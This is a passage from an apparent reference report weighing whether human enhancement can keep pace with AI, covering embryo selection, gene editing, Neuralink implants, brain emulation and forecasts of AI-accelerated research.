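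The first baby born after polygenic screening is only about six years old, born in mid-2020, so nobody has yet seen how these children turn out. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls the method experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling. In 2026, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* compared choosing embryos by a breast cancer risk score with choosing them by the usual grading of embryo quality. The embryos chosen by the two methods typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in their ranking on the risk score, and the researchers advised against using such scores on their own in everyday care. Selecting embryos for intelligence poses the same statistical problem.

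Scores also work less well in people whose ancestry differs from that of the original volunteers, who were mostly European. Merchant says the education score explains almost none of the variance among people of colour, but the commercial researchers report that their own score keeps about two-thirds of its effect in African Americans.

Laws on choosing embryos by expected IQ vary by country. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2025) lists Germany and Great Britain among those that prohibit it. Parents in the United States can buy the service. Live Science (2026) notes that the country has no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be before a company may sell it. Companies also face few requirements to disclose the studies behind their products.

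### Repeated selection in the laboratory

Repeated selection, usually called iterated embryo selection, could go much further because it isn't limited to the children one couple could have. Carl Shulman first described it in 2009. Technicians would choose the embryos with the highest scores, take stem cells from them, and grow these into eggs and sperm within about six months. They would then combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos, and select again. Ten rounds would take about five years, compared with two or three centuries for ten human generations.

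If every round gained as much as the first, ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 50 IQ points at an R² of 0.10, or 115 at Shulman and Bostrom's 0.5. The real gains would be smaller because each round uses up some of the genetic variation that the next one needs. The score also becomes less accurate, because many of its markers are only near the variants that affect intelligence, and crossing gradually separates them.

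Some enthusiasts expect far more. By one calculation, the human gene pool contains enough variation for a predicted IQ of about 1,700. The person who made it pointed to chickens, which breeders have made some 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, but accepted that the size of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs would limit the gains long before that. Another problem with the comparison is that breeders can weigh every generation of chickens, while nobody would test the intelligence of the embryos in this process, since they would never grow up. The laboratory would have to select embryos in every round using a score developed from ordinary people.

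No child has been born from eggs or sperm grown from stem cells, though researchers have bred mice this way. *Iterated embryo selection* describes making these cells as the main technical obstacle and cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first such birth, from the prediction site Metaculus. One healthy birth would still be far from a process reliable enough to run ten times in a row. Cost is another obstacle, though a programme could spread it over many children. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives a rough guess of $1 million to $100 million for a programme.

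Children born through repeated embryo selection would have little genetic connection to the people who raised them. To avoid inbreeding, the laboratory would need many donors, so the final embryos would resemble one another more than they resembled any parent. Surveys have found that between 13 and 28 per cent of the public approve of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compared such figures with attitudes to IVF before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, after which approval rose sharply. Unlike IVF, however, repeated selection mostly wouldn't give couples a child who was genetically their own.

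*New Paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, suggested that repeated selection might be the only kind of enhancement, apart from uploading, strong enough to change the odds of developing safe AI. MIRI couldn't say whether the odds would improve or worsen, since smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner.

### Editing embryos

Gene editing changes DNA directly. A technician puts an editing tool such as CRISPR into a fertilised egg or early embryo, where it finds a chosen sequence and cuts or rewrites it. Every cell that descends from an edited cell carries the change. The person's children may inherit it too, which is why biologists call this germline editing.

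*Embryo Editing* explains the advantages of editing embryos over selecting them. A couple can edit a single embryo instead of needing a large batch to choose from. If that embryo fails to implant, the next one can have the same edits, whereas with selection the next one has a lower score. Editing also avoids the diminishing returns of looking for ever rarer embryos.

The main obstacle is that researchers don't know which variants to change. A polygenic score can use a marker that merely sits near the variant that affects intelligence, but editing that marker would do nothing. Each variant also has so little effect that a large gain needs many edits. Suppose each edit adds a third of an IQ point and succeeds 99 per cent of the time (both numbers are invented). A gain of 33 points takes a hundred edits, and all hundred succeed in only about 37 per cent of embryos. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight,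 another company that sells embryo scores, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

Children have already been born from edited embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a Chinese court sent him to prison the following year. He had targeted a single gene, and his edits didn't match the natural variant he was trying to copy. Nobody has reported the birth of a child from an embryo edited for intelligence. Since 2015, the US Congress has used budget laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from reviewing trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

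### The generation delay

A person selected or edited as an embryo has to grow up before doing research. A prodigy might begin at fifteen, but most scientists need at least twenty years and often twenty-five. Parents who choose an embryo today will have a child in 2027 who starts research between about 2047 and 2052.

Repeated selection also takes time in the laboratory. If the technique for making eggs and sperm became reliable in 2033, and ten rounds began immediately, the children would be born around 2039 and start research in the 2060s. Better technology could speed up everything before birth, but it wouldn't shorten childhood.

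If the enhanced humans in the earlier table of growth curves first need twenty-five years to grow up, the fixed gap lengthens from twenty years to forty-five. AI doubles ten times before any of them starts work, which brings its lead to more than 16,000-fold.

### Editing adult brains

Editing genes in adults' brains would avoid the wait for a new generation. They would already be trained and could return to work once the treatment took effect. A virus or tiny particle of fat would carry an editing tool into the brain, where the tool would change many intelligence-related genetic variants in the cells.

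An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a gene-editing treatment would have to reach a large share of them. The blood-brain barrier, which protects the brain from most substances in the blood, keeps out many of the particles that could deliver the treatment, and the immune system attacks others. Safety is also harder to ensure than in an embryo, which a clinic can test after editing and discard if something went wrong. Surgeons could not find the damaged cells in an adult brain, and if each edit had a one in 10,000 chance of seriously damaging a cell, a hundred edits to every neuron would damage about 860 million of them.

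Even flawless gene editing might do little to raise an adult's intelligence, because many of the variants behind a polygenic score may influence how the brain grows in the womb and in childhood. By adulthood the brain has finished most of that growth and pruned many of its connections. Nobody knows what share of the variants still have an effect in an adult brain.

Doctors can already edit genes inside a living patient's cells. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease by using fat particles to carry a custom-made editor into his liver, where it corrected one letter of one gene. But the liver takes up fat particles readily, and the baby needed only one correction. No trial has shown that gene editing makes a healthy adult more intelligent.

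It would take a long time to learn whether editing adults' brains raises their intelligence. Geneticists can study people already alive to learn which variants go with higher test scores, but there is no comparable data on adults whose brains have been edited. Each experiment would take months or years, and animal tests could show whether a treatment was safe but not whether it raised human intelligence. Editing adults avoids the wait for a new generation to grow up, but developing the treatment could easily take as long.

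### Does reproductive genetics come too late?

Reproductive genetics covers all methods of choosing or changing a future child's genes. The objection to relying on it is that it may take too long. If superintelligence arrives within fifteen years, children born now will still be in school, and even supporters of reproductive genetics accept that it would then be almost useless.

Their main reply is that nobody should give such a short timetable a probability of more than about 80 per cent. They argue that current AI systems acquired most of their skills by copying what people had already written down. People still learn from far fewer examples and are better at inventing useful new concepts, so researchers may not yet have the ideas that a truly general intelligence needs. They think using AI to write code doesn't change this much, because coding never held up the most important research.

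They also calculate how much faster work on reproductive genetics could reduce the risk from superintelligence. Suppose that its arrival would be fatal without some lasting protection, and that enhanced people would find this protection in fifty years. Faster work could bring this forward to year forty. If superintelligence has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, the chance that it first arrives between years forty and fifty is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, so the faster work would reduce the risk by about 5 percentage points. At 10 per cent a year, the reduction is still about 1 percentage point.

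The calculation is correct, but its result depends heavily on the yearly rate. At 30 per cent a year, the benefit drops below one in a million. The calculation also rests on the strong assumption that enhanced people would succeed.

The supporters don't address METR's November report on the acceleration at Anthropic in their reply. The report counts against their point about coding because it measures how fast the models improve, not how much code the staff produce. It doesn't settle whether important ideas are missing, because the index behind it leaves out less clearly defined work, and OpenAI's researchers still give people most of the credit for the main ideas. A reader could accept all of METR's findings and still think truly general AI is decades away, though that view is harder to defend than it was at the start of 2026.

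Reproductive genetics is a small field, so it could still be worth funding as insurance. If superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of arriving within a few years, and the 5 per cent yearly rate applies only to the remaining 20 per cent, the benefit falls from five percentage points to about one. But nearly all of that benefit comes from futures in which today's shorter forecasts are wrong, or in which governments hold AI back long enough for the children to grow up.

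## Could brain implants or uploaded minds keep pace with AI?

Unlike reproductive genetics, brain implants and uploading wouldn't require waiting for a child to grow up. An implant connects an adult's brain to a computer. Uploading would replace the brain with a program that works the same way. Either would move some human thinking onto hardware that engineers can keep improving.

The best-known case for implants comes from Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes a 2018 interview in which he said the company's long-term purpose was a fast link that would let people live in symbiosis with AI. "We have a bandwidth problem," he said. "You just can't communicate through your fingers." His argument assumes that the brain produces thoughts much faster than the hands or mouth can send them, so a direct connection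 would transmit the rest.

### How fast people and implants communicate

Researchers measure the speed of communication in bits per second. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question, and ten bits are enough to pick out one of about a thousand equally likely options. Written English carries only about one bit per letter, because a reader can often guess the next letter from the ones before it. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, which is ten letters, or about ten bits, per second.

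The human rates in the table, the speech implant's word rate and the handwriting implant's rate come from Zheng and Meister. The Neuralink figures are the company's own, as reported by the French fan site Tesla Mag in *Neuralink*. Where a source gives only words per minute, the table converts them as it does for the typist.

| | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Advanced typist | 10 |
| Narrator at a comfortable pace | 13 |
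| Reading | 28–45 |
| Speech, averaged over 17 languages | 39 |
| Implant that decodes imagined handwriting (2021) | 1.5 |
| Implant that decodes attempted speech (2023) | 5 |
| Neuralink, typing by imagining finger movements | 3 |
| Neuralink, moving a cursor | just over 10 at best |
| Healthy person with a mouse, by Neuralink's figures | 8–10 |
| Language model writing 100 words a second | 500 |

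The last row is an illustration that uses an invented, though not unusual, speed. A company can run many copies of a model at once. Zheng and Meister expect machines to think at kilobits per second.

The cursor rates depend on the test and aren't strictly comparable with the rates for text. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance*, a 2026 study that used its own pointing tasks, reports only about 5 to 6 bits per second for a mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 for Brainfingers, a device that needs no surgery. Still, by Neuralink's own figures, its best user is roughly as fast as a healthy person with a mouse. That is a wonderful result for someone who can't move their hands, but it would give a healthy person almost no extra speed.

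### Is the brain waiting for the fingers?

If Musk is right, people should take in information much faster than they can act on it. Blindfolded speedcubing is a rough test of this. The player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. In one record attempt of 12.78 seconds, the player spent about 5.5 seconds looking. A cube has around 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the player took in about 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. Such players usually spend about as long looking as turning, but if their hands were the bottleneck, looking would take far less time.

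The body also has spare capacity. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, more than ten times the rate of speech, even with only 14 groups of joints, ten positions for each and ten readings a second. Angle's company, Paradromics, builds high-capacity implants, so he had a commercial reason to side with Musk, but he concludes that the mind may be limiting the body.

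Zheng and Meister reviewed almost a century of such measurements, including memory contests and video games, and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Some of their figures are three or four times higher, but the difference matters little here. The eye's light-sensitive cells take in over a billion bits per second, so the brain discards nearly everything it receives. Nobody knows why it keeps so little. The researchers predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second whatever implant he used, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

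Their evidence doesn't quite settle the matter because, as Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, all these people were using natural bodies. The brain could form plans faster than any experiment has yet recorded. But recording more neurons might not make that speed usable, Jiang explains, because detecting a word in the brain doesn't show whether the person means to say it. The word might be one of several candidates, or something the person is reading silently or has decided to keep private. Somebody has to choose and confirm the message, and the more an implant can read, the more there is to confirm. Jiang expects real gains at first, from fewer errors and better prediction, and then diminishing returns.

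Bits per second also don't measure how well someone thinks. A physicist who types slowly is still a better physicist than a fast typist with no training. The blogger mdserruya, in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, compares humans with bonobos, which have similar eyes, ears and hands but a differently organised brain. Giving a bonobo a perfect Neuralink would not make it human. For the same reason, a faster connection might leave people about as intelligent as they are now.

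### Loading knowledge into the brain

Another hope is that implants could put knowledge into the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI object that screens already do this, in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the visual system is good at absorbing words, so an implant would have to do better than reading, and just delivering the data faster wouldn't help.

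Zheng and Meister's figures show that the speed of delivering information to the brain matters little for learning. Someone who learned at 10 bits per second for a hundred years without sleeping would acquire about 30 billion bits, or less than four gigabytes. The optic nerve can carry up to about 100 megabits per second, so it could deliver that much in about five minutes. The brain would spend the rest of the century processing the information after it arrived.

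To skip that work, an implant would have to change the brain's connections directly and make the changes fit everything the person already knew. This would require knowing how brains store beliefs and experience, which Yudkowsky and Soares call the "data format" of thought. They say scientists are still far from decoding it, though they don't claim that doing so is impossible. The format may also differ from person to person.

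Physical skills are harder still. Jiang imagines copying a pattern of activity from one pianist's brain into another's. The pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles and hearing, and the small corrections that pianist has learned to make. Brain stimulation might speed up practice, but it is hard to see how it could replace practice. Jiang leaves open whether factual knowledge would be easier to load. It could well be, since facts don't depend on a particular person's body.

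### Adding computing power instead

An implant could also connect the brain to computers that did some of the thinking. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, writes the capacity of the combined system as Φ_H + ΔΦ′, where Φ_H is the brain's own capacity and ΔΦ′ is what the machines add. The skull limits Φ_H, but ΔΦ′ can grow for as long as engineers keep adding chips, so in principle the total could keep up with AI even if the brain's own capacity stayed the same.

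Kitamura assumes that any processing that makes a decision truly the person's own must happen in the brain. The machines can prepare the question, but the brain can't take in more than it can process, so the useful flow between them is at most Φ_H. However large ΔΦ′ becomes, the brain still limits how much the person can genuinely agree to.

Suppose a project involves a thousand decisions, each of which takes an AI one second to prepare and a person ten seconds to approve. The AI alone would finish in about 17 minutes, but with the person it would take about three hours, or 11 times as long. If the AI became ten times faster, it would finish alone in under two minutes, but with the person it would still take 2.8 hours, or about 100 times as long. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, an older survey of the arguments, niplav expects that AI-only systems might then outcompete those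 that include a person.

The obvious answer is for people to approve fewer decisions. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 essay, imagines everyone running a huge organisation of AI workers as its chief executive. A chief executive can steer a company with a few words a day, so 10 bits per second might be plenty. The essay argues that augmenting the brain is probably the only way to keep up with what AI will produce, though it prefers headsets and similar devices to surgery. It suggests that an AI with access to brain data might express what someone wants better than they can.

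This is a good reply to the complaint about bandwidth, but it changes what keeping pace means. An executive who can't follow the staff's work depends on the staff being honest and competent. Similarly, the person here can use the AI's abilities without sharing its understanding, much like the smartphone owner at the start of this reference. That might be a perfectly good life if the AI is aligned, but the gap in understanding would remain.

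Kitamura's own solution is to enlarge the part of the system that can consent, by adding brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. He treats their capacity as unlimited given good enough engineering, and that is pure assumption. In current demonstrations, according to mdserruya, a digital decoder does the real learning and the tissue contributes little. (mdserruya would rather grow a second, properly structured brain circuit alongside the first, which is no closer to existing.)

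An implant would probably give people a one-time improvement, while AI would keep improving. niplav gives the example of an implant that makes people twice as good at supervising AI, an advantage that disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. If AI doubles its ability every two and a half years, as in the earlier growth example, a twofold improvement in people would offset two and a half years of AI progress, and a tenfold improvement would offset a little over eight. Closing the gap would take one such improvement after another, and nobody has proposed a way to get them that doesn't consist mostly of adding more AI.

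### What implants have done for patients

Neuralink's first patient was Noland Arbaugh, who has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016. On 28 January 2024, a robot sewed fine electrode threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Vance writes in *The Merge* that before the operation, Arbaugh used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick in his mouth. He can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. Some of the threads later pulled back from his brain, but Neuralink reports that its fixes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 patients.

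Other patients have used the implant to make digital art and to feed themselves with a robotic arm. One medical student uses his for up to 17 hours a day. Neuralink says it has recorded no serious harm from the device and has begun a trial that aims to turn people's brain activity into speech.

Neuralink still has few patients. It had 12 in September 2025, 21 in January 2026 and just over 30 in November. Musk had promised high-volume production and entirely automated surgery during 2026, in a post reported by Newsmax's *Musk* (2025). Production may have grown, but the number of patients hasn't grown to match. In November the US Food and Drug Administration let the company start a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental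 and that even a successful trial wouldn't guarantee approval.

All of these results only partly restore what injury or disease took away. The implant gives patients another way to control a machine, but doesn't restore movement, sensation or natural speech. Apart from controlling a machine without hands, none of them has gained an ability that a healthy person lacks. Vance calls Arbaugh the closest thing we have to a cyborg, which is fair, but his implant doesn't make him cleverer, only faster at controlling a machine than he was with a mouth stick.

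Better implants would still be worth having. Angle argues that a blind person may want to see their children's faces, even if a computer could describe the room in a few words. He adds that reading a simple intention can require a detailed recording, just as a speed camera needs a sharp photograph to read a short number plate.

More detailed brain interfaces will probably require something other than wires, because every thread pushed into the brain displaces tissue. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes one alternative, for which Neuralink received the patent on 17 November 2026. Surgeons would place neurons grown outside the body on the surface of the cortex, and these would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read their activity, and light would send signals back. The patent doesn't show that this works in a person.

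Yudkowsky and Soares expect brain implants and uploaded minds to come too late to keep pace with AI. They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built in 1908 to compete with the Model T. Someone could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but only well after racing cars exist. They also argue that if a person with an implant could control ten computers at once, an AI could control a million, ten thousand times faster. They nevertheless support enhancing people for other reasons.

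The horse comparison illustrates their view but doesn't prove it, since horses weren't trying to improve themselves and had no control over the car industry. The past three years provide better evidence. Implants went from one patient to about thirty and came to perform about as well as a computer mouse, while AI progressed from helping with some code to leading a quarter of Anthropic's measured research.

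### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

Whole brain emulation is meant to overcome the brain's slowness by rebuilding it as software. The first step is scanning. Technicians preserve a brain with chemicals, set it in resin and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs every slice. Software then follows each neuron's branches from one slice to the next, and people correct it where it has wrongly joined two cells or cut one short. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The process destroys the brain, so a person could only be scanned after death.

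The second step is modelling, which turns the map into something that can compute. A connectome gives the number of contacts between two neurons, but not how strong the signal is at each contact, how learning changes it, or what happens when a chemical such as octopamine spreads through the network. Modellers need recordings from living brains to fill in these details. Otherwise, they have to infer them from the structure or guess.

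In the third step, a computer runs the model. It calculates each neuron's activity from moment to moment and connects the model to a real or simulated body, which supplies sensations and carries out movements.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which only has to behave like the original, from an emulation, which has to do so for the same internal reasons, down to some chosen level of detail. So a chatbot that sounds like a dead relative isn't an upload, however convincing it is. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer very well, but if anyone asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

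### The largest maps and models so far

The most advanced brain mapping has been done in fruit flies. In 2024 researchers completed a map of a female fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections, after hundreds of scientists and volunteers had corrected the mapping software's mistakes. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes a later, complete map of a male fly's brain. The largest maps of mammal brains cover only tiny pieces of the brain.

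| | Neurons in the whole brain | Largest map at this level of detail | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | About 139,000 | Whole brain | All |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, about 120,000 neurons | 0.2% |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, about 16,000 cells | 0.00007% |

People have fully checked only 104 of the neurons in the human sample.

On 7 March 2026, a startup called Eon Systems released a video of what it called the first upload of a brain with multiple behaviours. A virtual fly walks, cleans its head with its front legs, turns towards a smell and eats. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, examined how much of this came from a real fly. The wiring and the number of contacts between neurons were measured. In the 2024 model that first simulated brain activity from this map, another program predicted whether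 each connection excites or inhibits. The modellers gave every neuron the same electrical properties because nobody can measure them cell by cell.

Even so, the wiring alone explains a surprising amount. When the modellers switched on the virtual neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube, as it should. The model also predicted which neurons along the way could trigger the same movement without sugar. Experimenters tested these predictions by activating the neurons in live flies with light, and confirmed some but not others. The model is still far from a copy of a particular fly, which would have to include what that fly had learned.

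In late 2025 a team ran a model of the mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* gives the model's size as nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion connections and 86 regions. The team built it from databases of cell types and typical connections, so it represents mice in general rather than any individual animal. Other groups have run networks close to the size of a human brain, using very simple neurons. They showed that computers can handle the scale, but they didn't reproduce any particular person's mind.

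Recording brain activity may be the hardest problem. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at the same time, even in a worm with only about 300. The best result in mice is about a million neurons, or roughly 1 per cent of the brain. Physical limits may prevent anyone from recording every neuron in a mammal's brain. Researchers therefore hope to learn how structure determines function in small animals, then apply this to maps of larger animals' brains. That would remove the need to record every neuron, but no one knows yet whether it will work.

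### What a human emulation would take

The first complete map of a worm's neurons cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The true cost with current methods would be higher, since human neurons are much larger and more tangled.

The estimated cost of mapping a brain is falling quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a full map of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $7 billion to $21 billion in proofreading alone. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now puts it at about five years and $100 million. The essay attributes the drop to three advances. The first swells the tissue to twenty times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can image it. The second labels each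 neuron with its own combination of proteins, which shows up as a distinct colour. The third is better tracing software from Google.

A human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's. If cost rises in proportion to volume, mapping one human brain would cost nearly $300 billion, based on the new mouse estimate, and finishing in five years would take nearly 3,000 times the equipment. Costs would surely fall along the way, but the mouse estimate is itself a projection, because no one has mapped a whole mouse brain by these methods. Storage is another obstacle, since the raw images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), although the best compression so far could shrink this by a factor of up to 128.

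Running the finished model looks easier. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, a whole brain would take 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, which would fit in the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips. Large AI data centres already have more than that. The connections between chips would slow the model down, and human neurons may need more detail, but a lack of computing power is no longer the main reason that nobody can upload a person.

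The Asimov Press essay concludes that a human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades, though not the next few years. Its writer once found the idea absurd, but spent a year studying the subject and came to like the field. The conclusion is an informed guess, extrapolated mostly from brain mapping, which is the part of the field that is going well. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Superintelligent AI might do the remaining research much faster, but the gap between AI and humans would already have opened by then.

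### Could an upload keep up?

An upload would have two advantages that no biological person can have. Its owner could copy it like any other file, and each copy would start with everything the original knew. A thousand copies of an experienced engineer would need no childhoods or training. Faster chips could also speed it up. An upload running a hundred times faster than a brain would get through a year of thought in less than four days. (Whether it would still be the same person is a separate question.)

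niplav thinks this could help with alignment, because fast uploads with largely human values would have more time to find solutions before AI became dangerous. That depends on using them mainly for safety research, and on having them early enough.

Running faster and in greater numbers would make uploads weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense, like a human mind on a faster clock. To keep up with AI, they would also have to get better at thinking. Suppose chips double in speed every two years and AI software becomes twice as good every year (both rates are invented). After ten years, uploads would think 32 times as fast. AI would gain the same factor of 32 from chips and another factor of 1,024 from software, so its lead would grow about a thousandfold.

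Uploads could try to improve their own software, and because they would work quickly, they would have plenty of time to do it. But their software would be a human brain, which evolved and has no design documents, so they would be experimenting on minds they only partly understood. AI developers can discard a design that fails, but this would be harder to justify if the design were a person.

Uploads and AIs would also compete for chips. If an upload needs 4,500 chips and an equally able AI needs 100, the chips for one upload could run 45 AIs instead. Uploads would then cost more to run, but they might survive the competition because people valued them or the law protected them.

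### Could brain research help AI first?

Work on implants and uploading could also speed up AI. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that scientists might partly decode the brain's data format, and that AI researchers would use the partial result before biologists could finish. Uploading works only if scanning, modelling and running a brain all succeed, while an AI developer needs only one good idea and can test it in an existing system within months.

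Engineers have borrowed from biology before without a full map of a brain. The human retina contains millions of neurons but only about a hundred types, and it repeats the same small circuits across the whole field of view. Engineers copied this repetition in convolutional neural networks, which recognise images by applying one set of filters everywhere in the picture. These networks could read handwriting in the 1990s, decades before anyone had fully mapped even a fly's brain.

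If implants made people think better, AI developers could buy them as easily as safety researchers could. niplav thinks implants that raise intelligence without raising wisdom would speed up both sides and leave the balance between them roughly unchanged. A company that cared about safety could keep its best implants for safety researchers, but it would need a large lead over its competitors.

Some people hope that brain research will make AI safer, since a machine built more like a human brain might be easier to align. One of them, who wrote the Asimov Press essay, has grown less sure of this as AI has advanced.

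How much harm brain research could do depends on what AI still lacks. If today's methods are enough to reach superintelligence, developers don't need to borrow from the brain, and uploading will arrive too late to matter. If AI is missing some important idea, as the supporters of reproductive genetics believe, uploading has more time to succeed. But a half-understood brain is then also one of the likelier places for developers to find that idea.

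## Would superintelligent AI close the gap for us?

Biological enhancement, implants and uploading all look slow if people have to do the research. Optimists argue that superintelligent AI would do it for them. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, and on this view they could leave human enhancement to it. An AI that wanted to help would find out how to raise human intelligence far sooner than scientists could, so the gap would close soon after it opened. Kurzweil's timetable relies on a version of this argument, since he expects superhuman AI to help engineer the links between brains and computers.

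The argument assumes that the AI is aligned, that human minds can reach a comparable level, and that enhancement research is slow mainly because it lacks good thinking. It also assumes that people would accept whatever the AI designed for them.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the most detailed version. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicted that it would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. Such an AI is near the lower edge of superintelligence, so those 5 to 10 years would start at about the time the gap opens.

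He reasoned that about one major discovery a year, often a new way of measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that talent is the main constraint. Some of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it.

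Amodei expected much less progress on human intelligence than on disease, and nothing he described for intelligence amounts to people catching up with the AI. He thought AI could probably improve cognitive functions "across the board", and hoped it might find a way to make adult brains as adaptable as young ones, though he was very unsure about that. He expected uploading to take more than ten years even with AI's help.

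He has not withdrawn the forecast. In 2024 he thought the medical advances could all arrive in 7 to 12 years, between 2031 and 2036, if AI came quickly. In September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which gives the same dates. But he now puts much more emphasis on what has to go right first. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he described the earlier essay as a dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. By September he wanted AI companies to slow down so that work on alignment could keep up.

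### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) made a broader estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that AI's grows at least 25-fold a year, because companies have about 2.5 times more computing power for running models each year, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before. Once AI contributes as much research as people do, total research effort would grow at close to AI's rate.

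Their formula for how research effort becomes progress accounts for duplicated work and increasingly difficult discoveries, as the earlier formula for AI software did. Under this formula, a century of progress in ten years requires research effort to grow about 600-fold, or almost double every year. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped getting bigger and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, but research effort still grows about ten-million-fold over the decade, which would be enough for more than 300 years of progress.

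They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to be safe, because experiments and equipment would slow progress. The conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, provided AI matches human researchers and nobody agrees to slow it down.

The allowance for experiments is a guess, but the bigger problem with applying the estimate to human enhancement is that the century of progress is an average over all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that it could happen with no progress in medicine if mathematics, computer science and a few other fields moved fast enough. They name drug development as one of the areas likely to move more slowly. Someone could therefore accept their whole estimate and still expect enhancement to take decades.

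Both forecasts also measure the combined output of many projects, while developing a particular enhancement is a single project. A thousand laboratories can make a thousand discoveries in parallel without finishing any of them sooner. Amodei allows for this. He is open to 1,000 years of biological progress happening in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years' worth in one year, because experiments take time and some can't start until others have finished.

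### How much time faster thinking saves

For a single project, the simplest formula is:

total time = thinking work ÷ speed-up + unavoidable physical time

Suppose an enhancement needs 20 years of thinking and 10 years of trials, growth and manufacture, one after the other. People would take 30 years to develop it. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster would finish the thinking in about ten weeks, but the project would still take 10.2 years. The table also shows the same project with less physical work.

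| Speed-up in thinking | 10 years of physical work | 3 years | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 23 years | 20 years |
| 2 times | 20 years | 13 years | 10 years |
| 10 times | 12 years | 5 years | 2.3 years |
| 100 times | 10.2 years | 3.2 years | 5 months |
| 1,000 times | 10.02 years | 3.02 years | 3 months |

Speeding up the thinking tenfold saves 18 years. After a hundredfold speed-up, even instantaneous thinking would save only another ten weeks, while cutting the physical work by a tenth would save a year. (A hundredfold is a large assumption, given that METR put the speed-up in AI progress at Anthropic at about twofold.) Finishing this project ten times faster, in three years, would require cutting the physical work by about 70 per cent.

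The numbers are invented, but ten years of physical work is plausible. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulators.

### Which delays could AI remove?

Part of that time is bureaucracy. The US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the agency may have waited this long because it has to give 15 days' public notice. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved such vaccines in about two months instead of nine.

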